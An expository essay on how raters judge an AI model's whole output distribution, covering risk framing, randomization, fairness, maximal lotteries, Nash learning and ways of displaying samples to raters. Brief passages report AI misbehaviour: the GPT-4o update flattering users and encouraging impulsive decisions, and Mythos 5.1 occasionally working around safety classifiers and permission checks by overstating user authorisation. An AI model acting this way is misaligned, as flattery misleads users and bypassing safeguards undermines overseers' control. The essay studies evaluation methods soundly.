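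When raters score a single response, they should judge only how good or bad it would be for the person who receives it. They shouldn't mark a failure down further because millions of people use the model, since the developer already accounts for frequency when averaging the scores. They also shouldn't excuse a failure because it is rare.

Raters choosing between policies, however, have to weigh probabilities. If the same person will face a risk many times, the developer should calculate the combined results and show them to raters. Telling raters to think about the total is probably not enough, since the prompt in Ellis and Freeman's follow-up experiments had little effect. If the risk falls on different people, a total doesn't show how the risk is divided among them, so raters need to know both that each user has a 5% chance of a failure and that about 50,000 in a million will have one.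 They also need to know whether those failures would happen independently or all at once.

It may also matter whether raters see percentages or counts. Among people who ranked flu vaccines for a thousand patients, "no vaccine" averaged 7.5 when they read percentages and 8.8 when they read counts of patients. The format made no difference when people ranked the vaccines for one patient. The evidence that the format's effect depends on the number of patients was weak, but a developer could easily test for the same effect by giving some raters percentages and others counts.

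If raters choose P in one frame and Q in the other, collecting more ratings won't settle which answer to use. The raters have no special standing to decide, since they neither receive the advice nor release the model. Where users bear the risk and understand it, their attitudes toward it should count most, and a developer could offer them a more cautious setting. Users have a weaker claim where the risk falls on other people, as in driving, or where one error could reach everyone at once. Developers and regulators are then accountable for the total harm. But a developer that chooses the frame after seeing the results can pick the one that favors its preferred policy, so it should state the frame and its reasons before any rater sees a question.

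## Reasons to prefer a mixture to any single response

If a user receives only one response and their preferences obey the independence axiom, no mixture of responses is better for them than the best response in it. But people sometimes choose a coin flip over either of its outcomes, some because they can't make up their minds and others because they think a lottery is fairer than a deliberate choice. A developer may also want a model's responses to vary because its users disagree about which response is best.

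### Changing answers on purpose

People who face the same choice several times often answer differently. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people do this deliberately. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. Some pairs were easy, such as $4.25 for certain against a lottery that paid less than a dollar three times out of four and $4.80 otherwise. Others were hard, such as a lottery that paid $1.90 three times out of four and $3.85 otherwise against one that was equally likely to pay $0.80 or $4.70.

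When researchers repeated the same pair at intervals, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. The students might have forgotten their earlier choice or changed their minds, so the researchers also asked questions three times in a row and told the students they were doing so. Even then, 71% gave different answers to at least one question. Almost all of these changes were on hard questions, where 70% of students changed an answer, compared with 6% on easy ones.

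The researchers paid the students for only one randomly chosen round, so the students couldn't win a mix of prizes by varying their answers. A student who picked one lottery twice and the other once was in effect choosing a two-thirds chance of the first. At some point in the experiment, 29% also paid five cents to have a computer flip a coin for them. In a questionnaire, most of those who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so deliberately, often to hedge.

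In one theory that fits this behaviour, people have several standards in mind and judge each option by the standard on which it does worst. Suppose a rater can't decide whether a condolence message should be warm or brief. Message A scores 10 on warmth and 0 on brevity, and message B scores the reverse. Each message has a worst score of 0, but a coin flip between them has an expected score of 5 on both standards. The rater therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to either message, which violates the independence axiom.

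A preference for mixing would matter little if it arose only when two options were almost equally good. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva tested how common it is by offering students a series of choices between a coin flip for $20 or nothing and a certain sum, which rose from one choice to the next. For each choice, students could set the probability of getting either option, in steps of 10%. Under expected utility theory, a person should mix for at most one sum, the one exactly as good as the coin flip. On average, the students mixed for every sum from $5.30 to $11.90. About three quarters mixed over a range of sums in at least two of three such series, and only 21% never did.

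If raters behave like the students, they may be undecided between many responses that differ noticeably in quality. But the width of the range makes it harder to interpret each mixture as a considered preference. A person who dislikes risk should take a certain $11.90 over the coin flip, because it is more than the flip pays on average. Some students may have mixed because they couldn't rank the options or wanted to avoid blaming themselves for a bad result.

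### Do people want the mixtures they make?

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this by offering 900 people, recruited online, their own mixtures. In the first part, they mixed pairs of lotteries, either with a slider or by choosing ten times between the same two. In the second, they chose between a mixture they had made and one of the lotteries in it. Someone who had made a 70/30 mixture because it was better than anything else available should choose the mixture outright. Someone who preferred one lottery but chose inconsistently should lean towards that lottery when it is offered.

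In the basic version with a slider, 15% of the mixtures passed the test for a real preference, fewer than the 18% that random answers would have produced. About 76% fitted a pattern of inconsistent choice. Adeney concludes that anyone deciding for other people should probably give them the option they choose most often instead of reproducing their mixture.

The 76% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would also have fitted inconsistent choice 60 to 69% of the time. That rate is high partly because an even split in the first part counted as a fit whatever the person did next. Without the even splits, about 65% of the answers fitted, compared with 55% by chance. Some participants may also have failed to recognise their own mixtures. When Adeney told a separate group that one of the lotteries in each question would be their earlier choice, the share that passed the test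 for a real preference rose to 24%, above chance. The experiment therefore makes a widespread preference for mixtures unlikely, but it doesn't show that inconsistency explains nearly everything else.

A rater who prefers joke A on Monday and joke B on Tuesday may want the model to tell both, or may have no firm opinion. A developer who trained the model to match the rater's answers would treat both cases as a wish for variety. Adeney's test could help tell the two cases apart. After a rater chose A seven times out of ten, the developer could offer the rater a choice between a model that always tells A and one that tells A 70% of the time.

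Even a rater who deliberately flips a coin between two jokes may only be avoiding a hard decision, and may not care whether other users get the same joke. People may also want to randomise only when the options are good. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review this research in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* and mention early results in which people who liked to randomise between gains disliked doing so between losses. Raters who would happily leave the choice between two good jokes to chance might therefore object to a random choice between two flawed medical answers.

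### One treat and two children

Fairness provides a different argument for randomness, because it concerns what several people receive. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that if each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, and society's do too, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about society's preferences. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B, and giving it to either is equally desirable. The independence axiom of expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to A, but many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance.

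Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. Abigail wins the flip. Benjamin then points out that his mother preferred flipping a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to flip again. If she accepted this argument every time, nobody would ever get the treat. Machina answers that she can tell Benjamin he has had his chance, because the children's claims were equal only before the flip.

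Epstein and Segal show that a concern for fair chances can be consistent in this way. In one of their examples, social welfare is the product of two people's expected utilities. If the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and Abigail's chance is $p$, welfare before the flip is

$$p(1-p)$$

Like the earlier score for pairs of pictures, this score is 0 at either extreme and highest at an even split, so no fixed score for single outcomes can represent it. After the flip, the weights on the two children's utilities change to reflect the chance each child has already had, so giving Abigail the treat becomes the best choice.

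Harsanyi replied in 1975 that life already distributes talents and circumstances at random, and he asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery". Epstein and Segal agree that another lottery may add nothing if the natural one was fair, but they deny that this makes lotteries worthless where there was no fair natural lottery.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, questions whether a chance of winning has any value in itself. Suppose a device has the winner's name written on it, but nobody can read the name. An impartial observer doesn't care whether the name is Ann or Bob, so being unable to read it shouldn't change the observer's judgment. A coin toss is similar, since one person is bound to win and the other to lose. Fleurbaey argues that it creates only the illusion that both can win. But he accepts that it matters how the winner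 was chosen, and that it would be wrong, for example, to choose Ann because she is the niece of the king's butler.

On this view, a lottery is valuable because it prevents favouritism. Epstein and Segal quote a judge who made a similar point after sailors forced passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. He said the sailors should have drawn lots, partly to "guard against partiality and oppression".

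Some people randomise when their choice affects someone else. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a study by Miao and Zhong in which participants could mix two ways of dividing money between themselves and another person, and about half chose a mixture. In another study, about a third randomised between €7.50 for themselves alone and €5 for each person, but only 6% did so when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. A wish to be fair could explain the difference, but so could a compromise between generosity and self-interest.

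### Treating like cases alike

Diamond's problem arises when a model's responses distribute something scarce. Suppose users ask for a plumber in a town with two equally good ones. If the model always names the same one, that plumber gets all the customers. If it chooses at random, each gets about half, and no user is worse off. This case is easier than the one with the treat because there are many customers to share. Over thousands of requests, the plumbers get nearly equal numbers of customers as well as equal chances, so even someone who accepts Fleurbaey's argument can prefer the random choice.

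The opposite demand, that like cases be treated alike, is stronger when nothing is scarce. Suppose two students submit identical essays, and a model gives one of them 8 out of 10 and the other 6. Both had the same chance of an 8, but the student with the 6 has a reasonable complaint, because the model could have given them both the same mark. A mother with one treat can't give two children the same result, so equal chances are the best she can offer.

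An example that Fleurbaey discusses supports this distinction. In each of three lotteries, a winner gets 1 and a loser gets 0:

| Lottery | Ann's chance of winning | Bob's chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | 100% | 0% | Always unequal |
| A coin decides who wins | 50% | 50% | Always unequal |
| A coin decides whether both win or both lose | 50% | 50% | Always equal |

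Each lottery has an expected total of 1, so Harsanyi's sum of utilities doesn't distinguish them. Intuitively, though, the second is better than the first because the chances are equal, and the third is better still because the results are equal too. A model that gives every user the same answer resembles the third lottery, since its users all get a right answer or all get a wrong one. That is fairer between users, but one error then reaches everybody, which many people would consider worse than scattered errors.

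Benjamin's request for another flip is also a bigger problem here, because a parent can refuse it, but a user can usually ask a model again. If marks vary at random, a student who submits an essay five times and keeps the highest mark will tend to do better than one who submits it once, so the students no longer have equal chances.

### Matching a divided population

A developer might also want responses to vary because people disagree. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and co-authors called one version of this aim "distributional pluralism". A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer to a question as often as some reference population would. If 60% of the population would answer A and 40% would answer B, the model should answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

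This target is based on how people's preferences between responses are distributed, which may differ from the distribution of responses that any of them would want. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and 40 prefer B. All 100 might want the model to give the same response every time, because they value consistency, or all 100 might want an even mixture. The vote is compatible with either, and perhaps nobody wants the model to give A exactly 60% of the time.

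Matching the vote also gives fewer people the response they prefer. If the model always gives A, 60% of users get their favourite. If it gives A 60% of the time, users in the majority get their favourite 60% of the time and users in the minority 40% of the time, so the overall share is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The minority's chance rises from zero to 40%, but the majority loses more in total. Someone who cares about fair chances might accept this. A developer who chose $p$ to maximise the product of all 100 people's chances, as in the example with two children, would maximise $p^{60}(1-p)^{40}$, which is highest at $p = 0.6$. Matching can therefore follow from a view about fairness, but the developer has to supply that view.

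### Maximal lotteries

Another rule for a divided population looks for a distribution that no other distribution can beat in a vote. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose it as a replacement for standard RLHF. Let $M_{ab}$ be the number of people who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if

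$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,\pi'(b)\,M_{ab} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

If each policy draws one response, on average at least as many people prefer $\pi$'s response as prefer its rival's.

If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, any policy that sometimes gives B loses on average to one that always gives A, so the maximal lottery always gives A. Standard RLHF comes close to always giving A with the usual KL penalty weights, but a maximal lottery always gives A even when the vote is 51/49, and always gives B when it is 49/51.

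It mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, as in an example with three people ranking three colours:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. If a model always gives the same colour, there is another colour that a majority prefers. The maximal lottery gives each colour a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives red, this mixture ties when it draws red, loses by one vote when it draws blue and wins by one when it draws green, so its average margin is zero. The average is also zero against a rival that always gives blue or always gives green. Giving each colour in proportion to its share of first choices would produce the same even mixture here, so a developer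 can't tell from the mixture which rule produced it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries partly because standard RLHF can go against a clear majority. Suppose two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats red 3–2. But RLHF in effect ranks responses by Borda count, or how many comparisons they win. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red. If green weren't an option, it would favour blue. A maximal lottery chooses blue in both cases, because adding green doesn't change how many people prefer blue to red.

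### Comparing policies by win rate

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced. As in RLHF, raters compare two responses at a time. The developer then trains a preference model, which takes two responses $y$ and $y'$ and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't give each response a score of its own, so it can represent cycles. One policy's expected win rate against another is

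$$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) = \sum_{y,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi'(y' \mid x)\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

The goal of training is to find the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible. The method repeatedly draws one response from the current policy and one from a rival, then rewards the current policy according to how likely people are to prefer its response. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

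Munos and colleagues illustrate how Nash learning differs from RLHF with three types of people. The first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives response 1. If the shares are instead 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives response 2. The same small change in the population has only a small effect on Nash learning's policy, which gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

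Nash learning therefore compares whole output distributions, although raters compare only single responses. The win rate is an average over pairs of these responses, and variety doesn't raise it by itself. The policy mixes responses only because a rival policy could beat it if it always gave the same one. Someone who asks for one colour isn't choosing between rival policies, and in the example with Ana, Bob and Carla, two of the three people will prefer some other colour to whichever one the model draws.

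### A moral question and a factual one

Whether a model should match its raters depends on what they disagree about. Suppose users ask whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, and 60% of the population thinks they should. A model that matches the population will tell 60% of users yes and 40% no, but each user reads only one verdict and may not learn that many people disagree. The model could instead give every user the main arguments on both sides and say how opinion divides. Each user would then learn about the disagreement, and the model wouldn't need to vary its answer.

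The case for matching is stronger when one response can't include several views. If a novelist asks for a short speech on assisted dying by a randomly chosen voter, the speech has to take a position. If 60% of voters support assisted dying, then 60% of such speeches should support it, just as each digit should appear a tenth of the time when a user asks for a random digit. A developer still has to choose which population to match, since voters in another country might divide differently.

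Now suppose 40% of the population wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. Matching would give the wrong answer to about 400,000 of every million users. Even the people who hold the false belief have no reason to want this, since they presumably chose that answer because they thought it was true. A maximal lottery would always be right here because it follows the majority, but if 60% of people held the false belief, it would always be wrong. Matching would then be right 40% of the time, but that doesn't justify using it. A developer needs medical evidence to settle the question, whatever the majority believes.

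Uncertainty about a fact doesn't justify matching either. If the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being true and another a 40% chance, a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the answers in proportion is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would be better to tell every user how strong the evidence is. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers could say the same about assisted dying and regard the 40% of raters in the minority as mistaken. But raters who disagree about the answer will often disagree about what would count as evidence for it, so a developer can't correct their votes as easily as a vote about antibiotics.

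## How a rater can be shown a distribution

A model has more possible replies to a medical question than anyone could read, so a rater can judge the output distribution only through some display of it. A developer can show the rater a handful of responses, give the percentage of responses of each kind, or summarise the model's behaviour in writing. The same rater may accept a model when shown one of these and reject it when shown another.

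### A handful of samples

Raters who are shown samples read what users would read, and they may notice things that nobody thought to count. Specialists also work this way. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models, and many of them looked at five to ten responses to get a feel for a model. One had asked her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find unusual behaviour.

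She needed hundreds because small samples rarely include rare failures. If each response fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 4 responses | In 20 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 64% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 2,995 |
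| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A sample with no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even a model that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of giving ten good answers in a row.

Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose one fails 1% of the time and the other 2%, and a rater reads a hundred responses from each. The worse model will show more failures 61% of the time, the two will tie 21% of the time, and the better model will look worse the remaining 18% of the time.

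A developer could instead generate 10,000 responses, use a classifier to find the failures and show raters a few of them. Raters would then know what a failure looks like, but if they see two failures in a set of ten responses, they may assume a failure rate of 20% unless someone tells them the real one.

The layout also affects what people see. Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges many responses into one graph, in which each response is a path and shared wording appears only once. They compared it with a plain list in three studies of 40 to 47 people. People were more accurate with the graph when they judged which of two sets was more diverse, but more accurate with the list when they looked for specific differences or tried to understand a single set. The graph worked best for short responses with a similar structure. Whatever the layout, raters still have to decide what counts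 as a difference. One of the interviewed researchers had stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar.

### Percentages and the description–experience gap

A percentage can summarize thousands of responses, so it can convey a failure rate that no rater would discover by reading them. But people respond differently to a risk they read about than to one they sample for themselves.

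In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw a button for each option, and each press showed one random outcome. They could press both buttons as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

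The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons, so 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would imply. Hertwig and colleagues think something similar may lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccines. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while few doctors have ever seen this happen.

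Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from more than 6,000 people and found a gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and about 7.5 when both were risky.

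The choice between policy P, which always scores 7, and policy Q, which scores 9 but fails 5% of the time, is of the first kind. People facing such choices took a median of 14 draws. A rater who split 14 draws evenly between the two policies would read seven responses from Q and have a 70% chance of never seeing it fail.

Wulff and colleagues identify small samples as the largest cause of the gap. When people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But a gap often remains when experiments reduce or remove sampling error. Across eleven results from such experiments, it averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Those experiments used different questions and methods, so subtracting one average from another wouldn't give the share due to small samples. Researchers also disagree about what remains. In *The reversed description-experience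 gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues controlled for sampling biases and consistently found the opposite pattern, with rare outcomes getting more weight after sampling than after reading.

So a rater who sees a few samples will probably underestimate Q's failures, while one who reads "5%" may give them too much weight, as prospect theory predicts. When people had sampled every possible outcome, a median of 66% of their choices favoured the option with the better average in their sample. With written probabilities, 55% favoured the option with the better expected value. This suggests showing raters twenty of Q's responses, including exactly one failure, so that the sample matches the true rate. But for a failure rate of one in a thousand, a matching sample would need a thousand responses, which is too many to read.

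In the meta-analysis, small samples also exaggerated the differences between options. The median gap between two options' averages was about 40% of the larger average in people's samples, compared with 19% in the written descriptions. People gave extra weight to the last outcomes they saw, but only if they could choose when to stop, perhaps because they stopped once they had seen something convincing. A developer should therefore decide in advance how many responses a rater sees.

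Percentages have a different weakness, which is that they don't describe the failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, give or take 14 points. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the figure was 94%. Only the accompanying text describes what went wrong in the other conversations, where the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. A rater who saw only the percentages might have imagined failures that were much milder or much worse.

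### Why random output can look repetitive

Samples can also mislead raters about variety, because people expect random results to be more evenly mixed than they are. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky showed people sequences of hits and misses in basketball. People tended to see streaks in sequences typical of chance, and to call a sequence random when hits and misses alternated more often than chance would produce.

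Random samples contain many repeats. Twenty flips of a fair coin have a 77% chance of including at least four heads or four tails in a row. If a model gives each digit a tenth of the time, ten draws will include only 6.5 different digits on average, and only about one in 2,800 sets of ten draws will include all ten digits. A rater who expects ten draws to cover most of the digits will think this model repeats itself, and would prefer one that avoids repeats. A model can avoid repeats within one list, but not across ten users who ask separately.

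This mistake could change what a model learns. Suppose a rater would be content with women in 22% of a model's pictures of software engineers. At that rate, 61% of sets of ten have at least five men in a row. If the rater gives those sets lower scores for being too uniform, training will push the share of women above the 22% the rater wanted. In the extreme case, a rater who rewarded each change between neighbouring pictures would be using the score $2p(1-p)$ from earlier, which is highest when $p$ is one half.

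Small samples add to the problem. Hertwig and colleagues note that people who rely on them see the world as less variable than it is. For example, the variance in quality within a set of four responses, measured around the set's own average, is on average three quarters of the model's variance. Both effects make a model look less varied than it is, so raters who judge small sets may ask for more variety than they would want if they saw the whole distribution.

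A developer can test for this by including some sets drawn at random from the distribution that raters say they want. If raters reject those as repetitive too, the fault is in how they judge the sets.

### Written summaries

A summary such as "gives longer answers to experts and is sometimes overconfident about doses" can describe many responses at once. Writing one by hand would mean reading all the responses, so researchers have language models write the summaries.

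*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used two models to describe how one collection of texts differed from another. The first, called the proposer, read five texts from each collection and completed a sentence about how the second collection differed, for instance "is more positive". Repeating this with different texts gave 60 candidate descriptions. The second model, the verifier, then checked each description on 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection. A pair scored 1 if the description fitted the text from the second collection better, 0 if it fitted the text from the first better, and ½ if the verifier couldn't separate them. The system reported the five descriptions with the highest average scores.

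The researchers tested it on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. GPT-3 without extra training or a verifier produced a description close to the human one in 7% of cases. With both, a model of the same size did so in 61% of cases, and a larger one in 76%. The system's descriptions sometimes showed that researchers who used the data had misunderstood it. For example, one description showed that a well-known collection for studying subjective language really contrasted film reviews with plot summaries, which several recent papers had missed.

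The scoring rule has a serious drawback for rating models, because it favours common differences over important ones. Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and the old one never does. The verifier can't separate the other 99% of pairs, so "gives dangerous advice" scores 0.505. If the new model's answers are also slightly longer in 60% of pairs and shorter in the rest, "is longer" scores 0.60 and ranks higher. A developer who wants summaries to mention rare failures has to weight descriptions by how much they matter, and so has to make the judgment that raters were supposed to supply.

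The verifier also compares individual texts, so it can't check a claim about a whole collection, such as "these stories use only a few plots." Zhong and colleagues deliberately stopped the proposer from making such claims. A developer could still measure variety by drawing two stories from the same model and asking the verifier whether their plots match. Averaging the answers over many pairs would estimate the chance that two of the model's stories share a plot, which is one measure of variety.

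A good verifier will reject a difference that the proposer invents, but neither the verifier nor a rater who sees only the summary can catch one that the proposer overlooks. Verifiers also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are dangerous, and a verifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 585 responses, of which only about 15% are dangerous, and the summary will report a failure rate of almost 6% when the true rate is 1%. People can correct the rate by reading random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses.

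A biased summariser is harder to detect, because everything it reports may be true. It could describe one model's caution as "careful" and another's as "evasive", and raters would prefer the first model without having seen a difference between the two. Giving raters some of the responses along with the summary would help. Using summarisers from different companies would also help, though they may share blind spots.

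A summary may be the only practical way to show a rater very rare behaviour. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a rater would have to read at least 30,000 outputs to have a good chance of seeing one case. Anyone who judges the model on this point relies on Anthropic's monitor and Anthropic's description of what it found.

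### What the testers noticed about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had generally done well on standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. However, some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

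The numbers were probably accurate, but they did not measure sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked it, and the user trial recorded thumbs up and down, preferences between responses and how much people used the model. A flattering reply can do well on all of these. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward in training, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

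The episode doesn't establish that experienced testers are better judges than statistics. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they often did, blocking every release that felt wrong would have stopped good ones too. The testers' unease could have prompted a search for the cause, followed by a count of how often it occurred. OpenAI has since said that it will let such impressions block a release even when the measurements look good.

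Reading more replies one at a time might not have exposed the flattery either. If the model calls a user's business plan brilliant, the praise may be deserved. The flattery becomes clear only when another user proposes the opposite plan and gets the same praise.

### Judging mirrored prompts together

Tests of political bias use paired prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs, each containing the same request from opposing political positions, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly, even if each answer would be acceptable alone.

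In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader model reads both responses and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. The main score is the share of pairs it judges similarly helpful. As with the earlier score for pairs of pictures, fixed scores for single responses could not replace this joint judgment, because a thin essay is even-handed when paired with another thin one but not with a detailed one. The grader also scores each response separately for refusal and for how far it acknowledges opposing views, and these scores are averaged.

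In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. These two percentages show only the size of the gain, which Anthropic attributes to more equal treatment of requests for funny political stories and for persuasive arguments.

The grader for the 2025 results was Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with its judgments 92% of the time and Opus 4.1 94%, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political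 bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders had the same instructions, so they must have applied different standards of equal treatment.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of test. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The grader scores each response on its own, from 0 to 1, for signs of bias such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Comparing the average scores was enough to show that emotionally charged liberal questions drew more bias from OpenAI's models than charged conservative ones. The test could miss the difference between a good essay and a mediocre one if neither showed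 any of the listed signs.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because few people ask slanted political questions. If one prompt in a thousand were a slanted political question, nearly 10% of the responses to those prompts could be biased and the overall figure would still be below 0.01%.

Both companies rely on models as graders. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors surveyed users instead, who overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Neither users' perceptions nor a grader model's judgments prove bias, but a company that wants people across the political spectrum to trust its model needs to know whether they perceive a slant.

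Anthropic's main score also doesn't distinguish a consistent slant from chance variation. Suppose an unreliable model writes a detailed essay half the time and a thin one otherwise, whichever side it is arguing for. Its two responses will match in half of the pairs, so it scores 50%. A biased model that treats the sides equally on half of the topics and always favours the same party on the rest also scores 50%. The grader's record of which response was better would help to tell them apart, since the unreliable model's thin essays should be split equally between the sides. To check a single topic, a developer would need to sample perhaps ten responses to each of the two prompts and have the grader, or a person, compare the two sets.

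## Training on judgments of sets

Training on feedback about a whole set still has to change the model's probabilities for single responses. If raters prefer one set of ten pictures to another, the training method needs a rule for which of the twenty pictures to make more likely, and by how much. Several methods have such a rule, but in almost all of them the researchers or a model they instructed decided which sets were good.

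### Comparing sets with DPO

DPO tries to give the preferred response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one, where the implicit reward is

$$s(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Wang and colleagues extended DPO to sets of $k$ responses to the same prompt. The model draws the responses independently, so the probability of a set is the product of its members' probabilities. Taking the geometric mean stops larger sets from counting for more. A set's implicit reward is then the average of its members' implicit rewards. If $\bar s_+$ is this average for the preferred set and $\bar s_-$ is the average for the rejected one, training minimises

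$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)\big)$$

With $k=1$, this is ordinary DPO.

They also extended identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap $c$ between the two rewards instead of an ever larger one. Its loss is the squared distance from that gap. With only a few responses from each set, the averages are noisy, and squaring the noise makes the loss too large on average. Wang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the excess:

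$$\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_- - c\big)^2 - \frac{v_+ + v_-}{k}$$

where $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the variances of the implicit rewards within the two sets. This makes the estimate unbiased. The DPO version has no equally simple correction, so its estimate is biased for small sets, but the error shrinks as the sets grow.

The gains were largest for random numbers. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on their pairs of groups, then compared models on 100 new requests, counting the model with the higher entropy as the winner. Multi-sample IPO beat ordinary IPO 95% of the time, and multi-sample DPO beat ordinary DPO 80% of the time. But the ordinary versions already beat a model trained by imitation 98 or 99% of the time.

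For pictures of people at work, the preferred sets had one picture for each combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected sets came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the Simpson index for ten occupations that weren't in the training data. The index is the chance that two randomly chosen pictures show different genders or races.

| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
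| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitation | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
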